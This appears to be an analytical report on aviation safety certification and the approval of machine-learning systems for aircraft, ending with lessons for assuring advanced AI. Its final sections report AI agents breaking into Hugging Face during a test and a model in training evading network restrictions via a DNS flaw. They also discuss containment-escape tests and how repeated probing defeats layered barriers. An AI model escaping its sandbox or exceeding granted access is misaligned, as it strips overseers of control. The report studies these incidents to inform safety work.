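Including Lion Air, failures of the airplane caused six fatal accidents in ten years. If jets flew an average of 60 million hours a year (they flew 78.3 million in 2025, but far fewer during the pandemic), that is one fatal accident per 100 million hours. The British regulators had allowed one per ten million hours from system failures alone. Airliners have done much better than the target behind the standards, but this doesn't show that the standards were the reason.

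Standards can also reduce accidents that statisticians class as pilot error. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew into terrain has fallen by 94% in 20 years, while the share of flights with modern navigation and terrain warning systems rose from 68% to 99%. After engineers invented the warning system, the FAA set its minimum performance in a Technical Standard Order and issued an operating rule requiring airlines to install it. Airlines trained pilots to climb at once when it sounded. All these steps were necessary, so no part of the improvement is due to the technical standard alone.

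Airbus also reports that fly-by-wire jets, whose computers can stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, have a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. Airbus jets made 79% of fly-by-wire flights in 2025, so the company has an interest in this comparison. Airlines with better training and maintenance may also be more likely to fly newer jets. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

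IATA's regional figures are closer to an experiment, because airlines everywhere fly mostly the same certified jets. From 2021 to 2025, jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights at African airlines and 0.14 at North Asian ones, a nearly 40-fold difference, although the African rate rests on only about three accidents a year. Design approval can't explain a gap that large. Maintenance, training, airports, government oversight and the age of the airplanes are likelier causes. Airlines that have passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 and the rest had 2.55, but well-run airlines may also be more willing to be audited.

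None of these publications isolates the effect of technical standards. That would require comparing similar airlines that fly similar airplanes under different design rules, and such cases are rare because the rules are aligned internationally. The evidence is better for narrow measures. For example, no titanium rotor part has failed because of hard alpha since the reforms that followed the Sioux City crash. Standards probably explain much of why airplanes rarely fail, but much less of why some airlines have more accidents than others.

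### Downer's argument

Downer, of the University of Bristol, doubts that tests and calculations could have established this reliability in advance, and gives his reasons in *Rational Accidents* (2024).

He starts from the gap between what manufacturers claim and what they can test. Supporting a one-in-a-billion claim would take three billion hours of testing, but all the jets in Boeing's statistics have flown only 1.969 billion hours since 1959. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate from shorter tests, which are informative only if they resemble service in the ways that matter. Deciding which ways matter requires a theory of how the part fails, and that theory may be wrong. Another test can check the theory, but someone must again judge whether that test is realistic.

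Calculations have the same problem, because they depend on similar judgements. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) argues that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads to imperfect predictions. For example, the earlier fault tree depended on its two channels failing independently.

Downer's *Anatomy of a disaster* (2010) concludes that some accidents will happen even if everyone does their job properly, because a reasonable belief turns out to be false. Downer calls these "epistemic accidents". His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected a fuselage crack to turn at a reinforcing strip and open a small flap, which would release the cabin pressure safely. Instead, many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up.

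Aloha is a debatable example because ordinary error was also involved. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage, but better inspections would not have corrected the mistaken belief about how cracks spread.

Downer argues that airliners achieve such reliability, even if tests can't establish it, because manufacturers change designs slowly, fleets build up enormous experience, and investigators study failures closely. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) contrasts jetliners with nuclear reactors, which are fewer and more varied, so experience with one reactor is less useful for judging the next.

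### The bird test

Downer's essay *Epistemological Chicken* applies this argument to the test in which engineers fire birds into a running engine. Someone must choose the birds' weight, number and speed, where they hit and how fast the engine is turning. An artificial bird makes the test easier to repeat but less like a real strike, while the result from a real bird may hold only for birds like that one. Regulators have also changed their minds about what the test should represent. By the time of the essay, they had raised the weight of the single large bird from four pounds to eight (1.8 to 3.6 kilograms) for very large engines.

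The Hudson River ditching exposed a weakness in the test for flocking birds, which engineers had run at take-off power. That test was severe for the fan blades but comparatively mild for the parts behind them, because a fan at that speed throws much of a bird outwards, away from the engine's core. During climb the airplane is moving faster and the fan may be turning more slowly, so more of the bird can reach the core. The FAA later added a climb test for this reason.

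To pass the large-bird test, an engine only has to fail safely. Eschenfelder (2000), in *Jet Engine Certification Standards*, wrote for a US pilots' union that no engine then in operation was certified to keep running after swallowing one large bird, such as a goose. He also reported that the data were disputed in meetings about the rules. A later review by the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA, 2025) recommends ways to collect better data on bird strikes.

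Downer's critique shows that the bird-strike test can't measure how often birds will disable engines in service. But the FAA doesn't need the test to establish a rate of one in a billion, because an airliner that loses one engine can fly on the other. The critique is stronger against the assumption that one engine will keep working, since a flock can hit both.

### How standards preserve experience

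Supporters of standards can accept much of this and reply that standards preserve what the industry has learned from its failures. In 2010, the FAA began requiring airliner manufacturers to set a limit, in flights or hours, up to which evidence shows that widespread cracking like Aloha's will not occur. Airlines may not fly an airplane beyond that limit. The rule applies even to manufacturers that have never had such an accident. Without a binding rule, the lesson might have stayed within Boeing, or been lost when the engineers who learned it retired.

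Standards also help keep designs stable, because a familiar feature can be certified by an accepted method while a novel one may need special conditions. The committee behind the Part 23 rewrite saw this deterrent to new designs as a problem. But if Downer is right that slow change makes airliners safe, the cost of certification has a benefit that its critics overlook, because the standards are part of the reason designs change slowly.

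Experience improves safety only if someone uses it, and nobody connected the MD-11's ten broken bearing races before the Louisville crash. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and only 19% in Africa. An old design also gives little protection if the factory no longer builds it with the same care. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines 737 as an ominous anomaly because the error was so simple and preventable.

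### Prior confidence and failure-free service

Another reply is mathematical. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in an estimate of its safety. With Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, they combine confidence from the development process with evidence from service, using Bayesian probability, which updates an initial belief as evidence arrives.

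Suppose careful development justifies 90% confidence that a flight-control program has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. A program without such a fault will never fail in that way, however long it flies. The other 10% covers programs that do have a fault and fail at some unknown rate λ. After T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another N hours is:

[0.9 + 0.1e^(−λ(T+N))] ÷ [0.9 + 0.1e^(−λT)]

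Let both T and N be 60 million hours, the lifetime flying of 1,000 airplanes in the earlier example. Nobody knows λ, so a cautious analyst picks the value that gives the worst answer. A program with a very high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate would probably survive. The worst value lies between them, at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour:

[0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237] ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487] ≈ 0.974

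The chance of a catastrophe in the next 60 million hours is therefore at most 2.6%. Without knowledge of the development, the same service record would support a much weaker claim. If all failure rates had seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of a catastrophe over another period as long as the record would be 50%.

The table gives the highest possible chance of a catastrophe in the next 60 million hours for two levels of initial confidence.

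| Failure-free hours so far | 90% initial confidence | 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 6 million | 7.3% | 0.72% |
| 60 million | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| 600 million | 0.37% | 0.035% |

Before a new aircraft type enters service, the regulator can rely only on its initial confidence that the type is safe. But the fleet is small at first, so the regulator needs assurance for only a few thousand hours. Each month without a failure then supports a little more flying the next month.

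The calculation assumes that future flights resemble past ones, that nobody changes the software and that someone would notice a failure. "No fault" must also mean no faults in the requirements, such as those behind the MCAS crashes.

The 90% is the hardest assumption to defend. Its best source is the record of earlier programs that engineers developed the same way. But that record is relevant only if the new program resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, so Downer's objection applies here too. The Bayesian argument answers him well for a modest change to a familiar system but poorly for something new.

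### The early record of new types

These views make different predictions about a novel airplane with no service history. If standards provided all the assurance, an airliner that met the latest rules would be at least as safe as its predecessors from its first day. Downer's account predicts trouble wherever the design departs from experience, even if the design did well in tests. The Bayesian argument predicts that most of the uncertainty lies in the early years, and that less familiar designs have more of it.

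The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, fits Downer's prediction closely. Two Comets broke up in 1954 because of metal fatigue in the cabin, after about 1,290 and 900 flights. A test section had lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier pressurised that section well beyond normal levels, which made the metal around its weak points more resistant to fatigue than in the fleet it was supposed to represent.

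The Airbus A320 introduced fly-by-wire controls and a new kind of cockpit to ordinary airliners in 1988, and three A320s crashed in the first four years. Investigators did not find that the flight controls had failed, but in two of the crashes the pilots had probably selected a different automatic descent mode from the one they intended. Airbus's accident curve for fly-by-wire jets starts in their tenth year, so these early crashes appear only as part of a ten-year average. The A320 family later became one of the safest in service.

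The Boeing 787 had two serious lithium battery failures in January 2013. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the plane for about three months. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the two failures happened before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, a rate at least 200 times the estimate. The 787's composite fuselage, an equally bold change, has had no comparable failure.

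Crash rates for individual aircraft types are hard to interpret because they rest on so few crashes. Boeing gives 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures for the 737 MAX, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 generation. Both MAX crashes occurred within two years of its entry into service, so its early rate was much higher. The Airbus A350's rate is 0.46, but this reflects a single runway collision in Tokyo in which everyone on board the A350 escaped. Several other new types, including the A220 and A330neo, have had no fatal hull losses, but this is weak evidence of a low crash rate. A type with two million flights and no crash could still have a true rate of 1.5 per million, using the same 95% confidence as for software tests.

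Most recent airplane types have entered service without an early fatal crash, so certification is meaningful evidence that a new type is safe. But when a new type did get into trouble, the cause was often a new feature, sometimes a small one. MCAS, for example, was one new function on a design from the 1960s. Design stability therefore has to apply to individual functions as well as to the whole airplane.

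The FAA has sometimes tied what an airplane is allowed to do to its service record. In the 1980s it let two-engine airliners fly up to 120 minutes from an airport only after the engine type had a good record, and up to 180 minutes only after another year. In 1995 it accepted extra testing, including about 1,000 flights, in place of that record and let the Boeing 777 start at 180 minutes. No passengers died in a 777 crash for its first 18 years, which supports that decision. But in the 777's first major accident, in London in 2008, both engines lost thrust because of a kind of ice blockage in the fuel system that was unknown when regulators approved the airplane.

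## Machine learning on board aircraft

A neural network has no service record when it first flies, and engineers don't develop it by the process that gives regulators their initial confidence in conventional software. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by running examples through it and changing the weights until its outputs are close to the right answers. This suits tasks that are hard to write down as rules, such as perceiving the surroundings in poor visibility or predicting the best flight path (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

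The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Regulators can examine a learned network before it flies, as they do other software, but they can't examine every version of a learning network, so the FAA treats learning AI as a lower priority and a subject for research. The methods below are for learned networks.

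### Where the software standards stop working

Under DO-178C, engineers must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, describes a small network that estimates how far an airplane is from the runway centreline and which way it is pointing, using a picture of the runway reduced to 128 grey squares. The network has about 2,300 adjustable numbers. One of them might be 0.083, and no engineer could name the requirement it serves or say what would go wrong if it were 0.09. The FAA's roadmap describes the links between levels of requirements as broken at this point.

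Coverage tests also lose their meaning, because the code that runs a network is just a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and typically replaces negative totals with zero. Processing a single picture can run every statement and take every decision both ways. This would satisfy even MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure, without showing whether the weights are any good. Engineers could instead record which of the network's 32 internal neurons are on or off for each picture. But 32 neurons have about 4.3 billion on-off combinations, and although many of these may never occur, each one that does covers many different pictures.

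A reviewer can check line by line that the code that runs a neural network is correct, but can't judge the network's weights by reading them. The FAA also expects failure modes and effects analysis to be difficult, since it may be impossible to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It still intends to apply the existing standards to the code and chips that run the network, so only the learned function needs new methods.

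With fixed weights, a learned network normally produces the same output for the same picture, so EUROCAE's description of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" is misleading for such a network. The difficulty is predicting the network's output for a picture that nobody has tried.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's response is learning assurance, a controlled process by which data, training and testing give confidence in a learned model. It grew partly out of work by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, which published a first report on design assurance for neural networks in 2020. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For the runway network, the main steps would be:

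1. **Define the operational design domain (ODD).** Engineers state the conditions under which the network is meant to work, such as the runways, lighting, weather, speeds and camera positions.
2. **Set data requirements.** They specify how many pictures they need for each combination of conditions and how accurate the labels must be. They keep the final test pictures away from the people training the network.
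3. **Train the model.** They choose the network's size and the training method, and record both so that others can repeat the work.
4. **Verify the learned model.** They test it on new pictures from every part of the ODD, including rare conditions and slightly distorted images.
5. **Verify the implemented model.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again there, because the conversion may round the weights and change some outputs.

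The first step, defining the operational design domain (ODD), is harder than it looks. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) defined an ODD for a collision-avoidance network in finer detail than earlier researchers had for the same use. Any condition the engineers leave out of the ODD will probably be missing from the data too.

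Paul and colleagues show how much this matters by listing the squared errors (lower is better) of networks trained on pictures from different times of day.

| Training pictures | Error on afternoon pictures | Error on night pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 3.7 | 15.7 |

A developer who tested the first network only in the afternoon would not know that its error was 21 times larger at night. The network trained on all four conditions is much better, but its error at night is still about four times its afternoon error. An average over the whole day would hide this difference, so developers should report results separately for each part of the ODD.

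### What 18,400 tests can show

EASA's guidance asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the ones its developers used. The simplest such bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. After n independent tests, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most:

2e^(−2nε²)

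For 95% confidence that the measurement is within 0.01 of the true rate, this must be no more than 0.05:

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

So if a network misjudged 2% of 18,400 independent pictures, its developers could be 95% confident that the true rate was between 1% and 3%. Paul and colleagues list 26,396 test pictures, which would narrow the margin to about 0.8 percentage points either way. But a camera recorded those pictures at one frame per second. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the set contains less information than the same number of independent pictures would.

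This precision is useful for choosing between networks, but it is far too coarse for aviation's limit on catastrophic failures. Measuring an error rate to within 10⁻⁹ would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ tests, or nearly six billion years at ten tests a second. Hoeffding's formula requires more tests than necessary when errors are very rare, so it is fairer to use the earlier formula for tests without a failure. With no errors in 18,400 tests, that formula would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1.6 in 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion would again take about three billion independent tests.

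These rates are per picture, but the safety limit is per flight hour. One misread picture may do no harm, because an airplane can't swerve far in a tenth of a second. A long run of misread pictures is much more dangerous, and is most likely in conditions the network wasn't trained for.

A developer might hope to skip the separate test and derive a guarantee from the training data. The difficulty is that training picks one network out of a vast number of possible ones, and a simple guarantee has to hold for all of them. If each of the 2,290 weights takes 32 binary digits, there are 2^73,280 possible networks, and the number of training pictures needed for the same margin rises to:

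(73,280 × ln 2 + ln 40) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 254 million

The actual training set had 179,327 examples. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA acknowledges in its guidance that these are typically too loose for large networks. Even a tight bound would apply only if the conditions in service matched those in the data.

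### The FAA's runway-alignment study

Paul and colleagues, a team from GE companies, tried to build a safety argument for a network whose failure would be catastrophic. The FAA published their report in July 2026 as DOT/FAA/TC-26/20, but it isn't FAA policy. The hypothetical system would steer an airplane towards the runway centreline after touchdown, for example if the pilots were incapacitated. The team had previously tried its method on a system at assurance level D, and assumed level A this time to give the method a harder test.

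Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate perception unit. An input filter in each unit rejects pictures outside the range of the training data. A network then estimates the airplane's heading and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The safety argument uses the "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to standards such as DO-178C. Instead of completing a fixed list of objectives, the applicant must show that the product has three properties:

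- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers defined is correct and complete, compared with the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because engineers can't divide a network into required and unrequired parts as they can with conventional code. Paul and colleagues therefore ask for a list of every way the component could contribute to a hazard, and a requirement to address each one. The list includes ordinary mistakes, because no network is right every time, and a wrong answer to a valid picture, though expected, could still steer the airplane off the runway.

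One requirement is that the training data include all known variations that can affect the output, except deliberate attacks. Another is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The second requirement is weak if the three units run the same network, because darkness or an unusual runway marking could make all of them give the same wrong answer. This common-cause problem also invalidated the earlier two-channel fault tree. Ten cycles may also be too long. If each cycle lasted one second, like the interval between the training pictures, an airplane rolling at 60 knots would travel about 300 metres before the announcement. In the version of the system without a pilot, nobody would be there to act on the announcement.

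The study offers much more argument than evidence. It sets out what an applicant would have to prove, but leaves them to choose the methods and supply the proof. Its images came from a flight simulator and show one runway from a camera on the right wing, so they can't support claims about the other two cameras or about real runways. Paul and colleagues also concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that anyone has identified all the failure conditions, although their case for innocuity depends on it.

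The study leaves several questions open, including how to define an abnormal picture for the input filter and how to test whether data represent complex conditions. The most serious is how to give a network a failure probability, as engineers do for a sensor. Without one, engineers can't complete a fault tree that includes the network. The study is a useful list of unsolved problems, but it doesn't show that anyone could certify a level A network today.

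### Monitors and safety nets

Engineers can rely less on a network by adding a runtime monitor, a conventional program that checks the network's outputs during operation and hands control to a conventional backup if they go outside safe limits. Engineers can develop the monitor and backup to level A, and if both are independent of the network, the network itself might need only level C. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown some machine-learning systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to level C.

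Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake on one landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. Together they fail on one landing in a million. For them to fail on only one in a billion, the monitor could miss only one mistake in a million, and its developers would have to demonstrate that rate. The monitor also must not interrupt too many good landings.

The FAA's roadmap asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary system. One reasonable answer is that the backup may be less capable, for instance if it can only brake to a stop. The monitor is often harder to build than the backup, because it may need its own way of finding the runway to recognise that the network has misread a picture.

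Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use "safety net" for a different arrangement, which corrects the network's known mistakes without handing over to a backup. They applied it to simplified versions of ACAS X, a new generation of the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Its designers calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store the results in a table. Even a heavily reduced table would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, but a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes.

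The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table and compared each network with the table at every point on a grid of situations. They stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the computer first looks for a stored correction and uses the network only if there isn't one, so the result is correct at every grid point, however poor the network. The sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), each slightly more than a megabyte.

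| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and ACAS X needs only one a second. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally be a serious error, but it is legitimate here because the grid contains every case that the guarantee covers, so the networks don't have to generalise.

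The guarantee doesn't cover situations between the grid points. The computer rounds these to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues used formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, to check a similar system over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The simplified horizontal system also fixes both aircraft's speeds, at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues warn that a version for the full ACAS X would be considerably larger.

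The saving in memory is less impressive than it looks, so the work is better evidence for the method of assurance than for its efficiency. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for a much larger table. A plain list with one byte for the best advice at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net as built. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB.

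A safety net also requires a right answer for every possible input, which is feasible for a table of collision advice but not for a camera. Even the runway network's tiny picture, with 128 squares each in one of 256 shades of grey, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Vision systems will have to rely on testing, monitors and other sources of information.

### How EASA and the FAA differ

EASA is writing general rules for AI, while the FAA is starting from individual applications. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people:

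| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Acts under human oversight, in cooperation with a person |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

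EASA also publishes concept papers, which give non-binding guidance. The proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August. For actual projects, EASA has used special conditions, such as *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022).

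The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they already require a system to do its intended job and keep its failures acceptable, however engineers built it. The agency lacks a means of compliance, so it agrees criteria with each applicant in issue papers and encourages companies to begin with less critical functions. In the roadmap, it planned position papers for early 2026 on particular uses but gave no date for advisory circulars. In 2024 the agency thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years.

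The agencies also describe the technology differently. EASA's Level 2 includes "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". In its roadmap, the FAA tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, and states that it can't be a copilot. The FAA reasons that pilots need to know how a system malfunctions, and a network doesn't fail the way a colleague does. Human terms can also obscure the designer's responsibility. EASA includes ethics in its framework, while the FAA considers bias only where it affects safety, for example if a pilot-health monitor worked better for some ethnic groups than for others.

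With its approach, the FAA is less likely to set rules for a technique before anyone knows how it fails, but EASA's approach gives manufacturers earlier notice of what they will have to show.

### ED-324/ARP6983 and the first approvals

ED-324/ARP6983 is the industry standard intended to fill this gap. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop it. According to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021 and a taxonomy of terms in December 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025.

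The publication date has slipped at least twice. EUROCAE once aimed for 31 December 2025, and the committee's slides from August 2025 gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's latest target is 31 December 2026. Once the standard is published, regulators will have to decide whether to accept it as a means of compliance, and for which systems.

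Forecasts of the first approvals have also been too optimistic. Daedalean planned to have a traffic-detection system certified to level C in 2023. But in October 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager expected the first certification of a Level 1 system to be possible in 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also by Dubois, listed the likely first uses as runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. Daedalean has also tested landing guidance in a small jet, but a test flight doesn't require the assurance needed to carry airline passengers. None of these announcements reports an approval.

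ACAS X is better established, with industry standards dating from 2018. The FAA's roadmap cites it as a use of machine learning because computers derived its logic from weighted models of risk. But the standard version stores the results in a fixed table, which engineers can check entry by entry before it flies. The neural networks that might replace that table are still proofs of concept.

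## What carries over to the assurance of advanced AI

The neural networks that aviation regulators are struggling to approve each have one job, such as finding the centreline of a runway, whereas a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Even so, work on managing AI risk often borrows from civil aviation, as well as from nuclear power, medicines and finance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for features that the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries share. Some parts of aviation's method carry over easily because they mostly require good records, but the parts that depend on knowing how the product fails are much harder to transfer.

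### A function to approve

The FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it judges software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane, because the hazards lie in what the software affects. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that these requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it works that way, and write an overall argument that it is safe.

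The maker of a general-purpose model can't do the first five steps properly, because it doesn't know where customers will use the model. The next two are difficult for any neural network, even one with a single job. In a paper from early 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and national frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Even a more ambitious research proposal, "guaranteed safe" AI, explicitly covered only three of the eight steps. Companies have since added to their procedures.

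The obvious reply is to limit the model's use. A hospital can define the job it wants a model to do and assess its hazards. The model's maker would then be like a battery maker whose authorisation doesn't cover installation. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company maintaining the model may update it without telling the hospital. A battery supplier can't change an approved design in this way. The hospital would need a fixed version of the model and advance notice of any change.

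Limits on use don't cover harm that a model causes before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. So any approval has to cover training and testing as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. This is a reasonable counterpart to test flights before passenger service. The stages control who can use the model and what it can reach, but they don't define what it is for.

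### How much harm, and how often

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The FAA would classify the loss of one airliner as catastrophic, but that loss would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

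Neither definition includes a permitted probability, and regulators can't simply copy aviation's one in a billion. British regulators derived that figure from an accident rate, and AI has no comparable record and no obvious equivalent of a flight hour. If a model does 100 million tasks a day, one serious error per billion tasks means one every ten days on average. That rate may be tolerable for losing a file, but not for helping someone make a nerve agent.

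Bloomfield and Rushby regard how much risk to tolerate as a social and political decision. They also warn against considering only the worst cases, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a widely used system repeats it millions of times. Aviation's severity classes help because they make engineers consider every level of harm, but AI lacks a public body with the authority to set the limits.

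### Testing a statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that such a body set a permitted failure probability, and the range of inputs it applies to, before the developer tests the system. This is the best part of their proposal, because the developer couldn't relax the limit after seeing the results.

The developer would then use two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't require access to the network's weights. For a network that recognises pedestrians, they work roughly as follows:

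1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
2. For each copy, record the network's confidence in the wrong answer that it rates highest.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often an altered copy would cause a failure.
5. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results, and use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in the average.

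Levy and Perl illustrate the process with an emergency braking system for cars, using a limit of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence. They say that Hoeffding's formula gives the required number of samples in advance, but they don't calculate it. A margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which is as impractical here as it was for the runway network. That margin would also use up the whole limit, so the network could pass only with a measured rate of zero.

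Fitting a bell curve to ordinary results is an unreliable way to estimate the rate of very rare failures. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average. If the true standard deviation were 5% larger than the estimate, the failure rate would be about 5.5 in a billion. A few thousand samples also can't show that the results still follow the curve that far out.

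The published checks are far less precise than this. In one that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA estimated that a language model would withstand 94.44% of random typing errors, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the 10⁻⁹ limit. Results for typing errors also often don't follow a bell curve, and then the method's formal guarantee doesn't hold.

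The method starts from pictures that the network gets right, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom the network misses in an ordinary picture. It also excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range. The braking example includes no measurements from a real system. The method could support a modest claim about a narrow task, but Levy and Perl haven't shown that it can support a claim to meet aviation's limit even for a braking camera, let alone for a general-purpose model.

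### Barriers that an agent can probe

If nobody can show that the model is safe enough, protection has to come from what surrounds it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which apply the same idea as the runtime monitors for aircraft networks. A guard helps most when checking is easier than doing the task. For example, software can easily block an agent's connection to a forbidden address, but it can't easily judge whether the agent's research plan is sound.

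OpenAI describes four layers of protection, which draw on alignment (training a model to act as people intend), monitoring, and sandboxes that isolate the model. It believes developers should train frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

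These layers look like the backups on an airliner, and they share the same weakness if one fault can defeat several of them. They also face a problem that fault trees don't cover. A broken wire stays where it broke, whereas an agent or a hostile user can try one route after another. Suppose the barriers together fail to stop one dangerous attempt in 10,000. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is:

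1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

An attacker who learns from each failure would do better than one who doesn't. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions through a flaw in how DNS, the internet's address system, was configured. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The nuclear industry has a better starting point for this problem than aviation's failure rates. Its engineers define a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant must withstand, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering the same idea for AI. OpenAI does something similar when it has teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment. The test is sensible, but passing it shows only that those models didn't find a way out, and the next model may be better at finding one.

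Removing a capability is better than detecting its misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. A training cluster with no physical connection to the internet would offer similar assurance that an AI couldn't escape that way, but it would be less useful for research.

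### Tracing a model and its instructions

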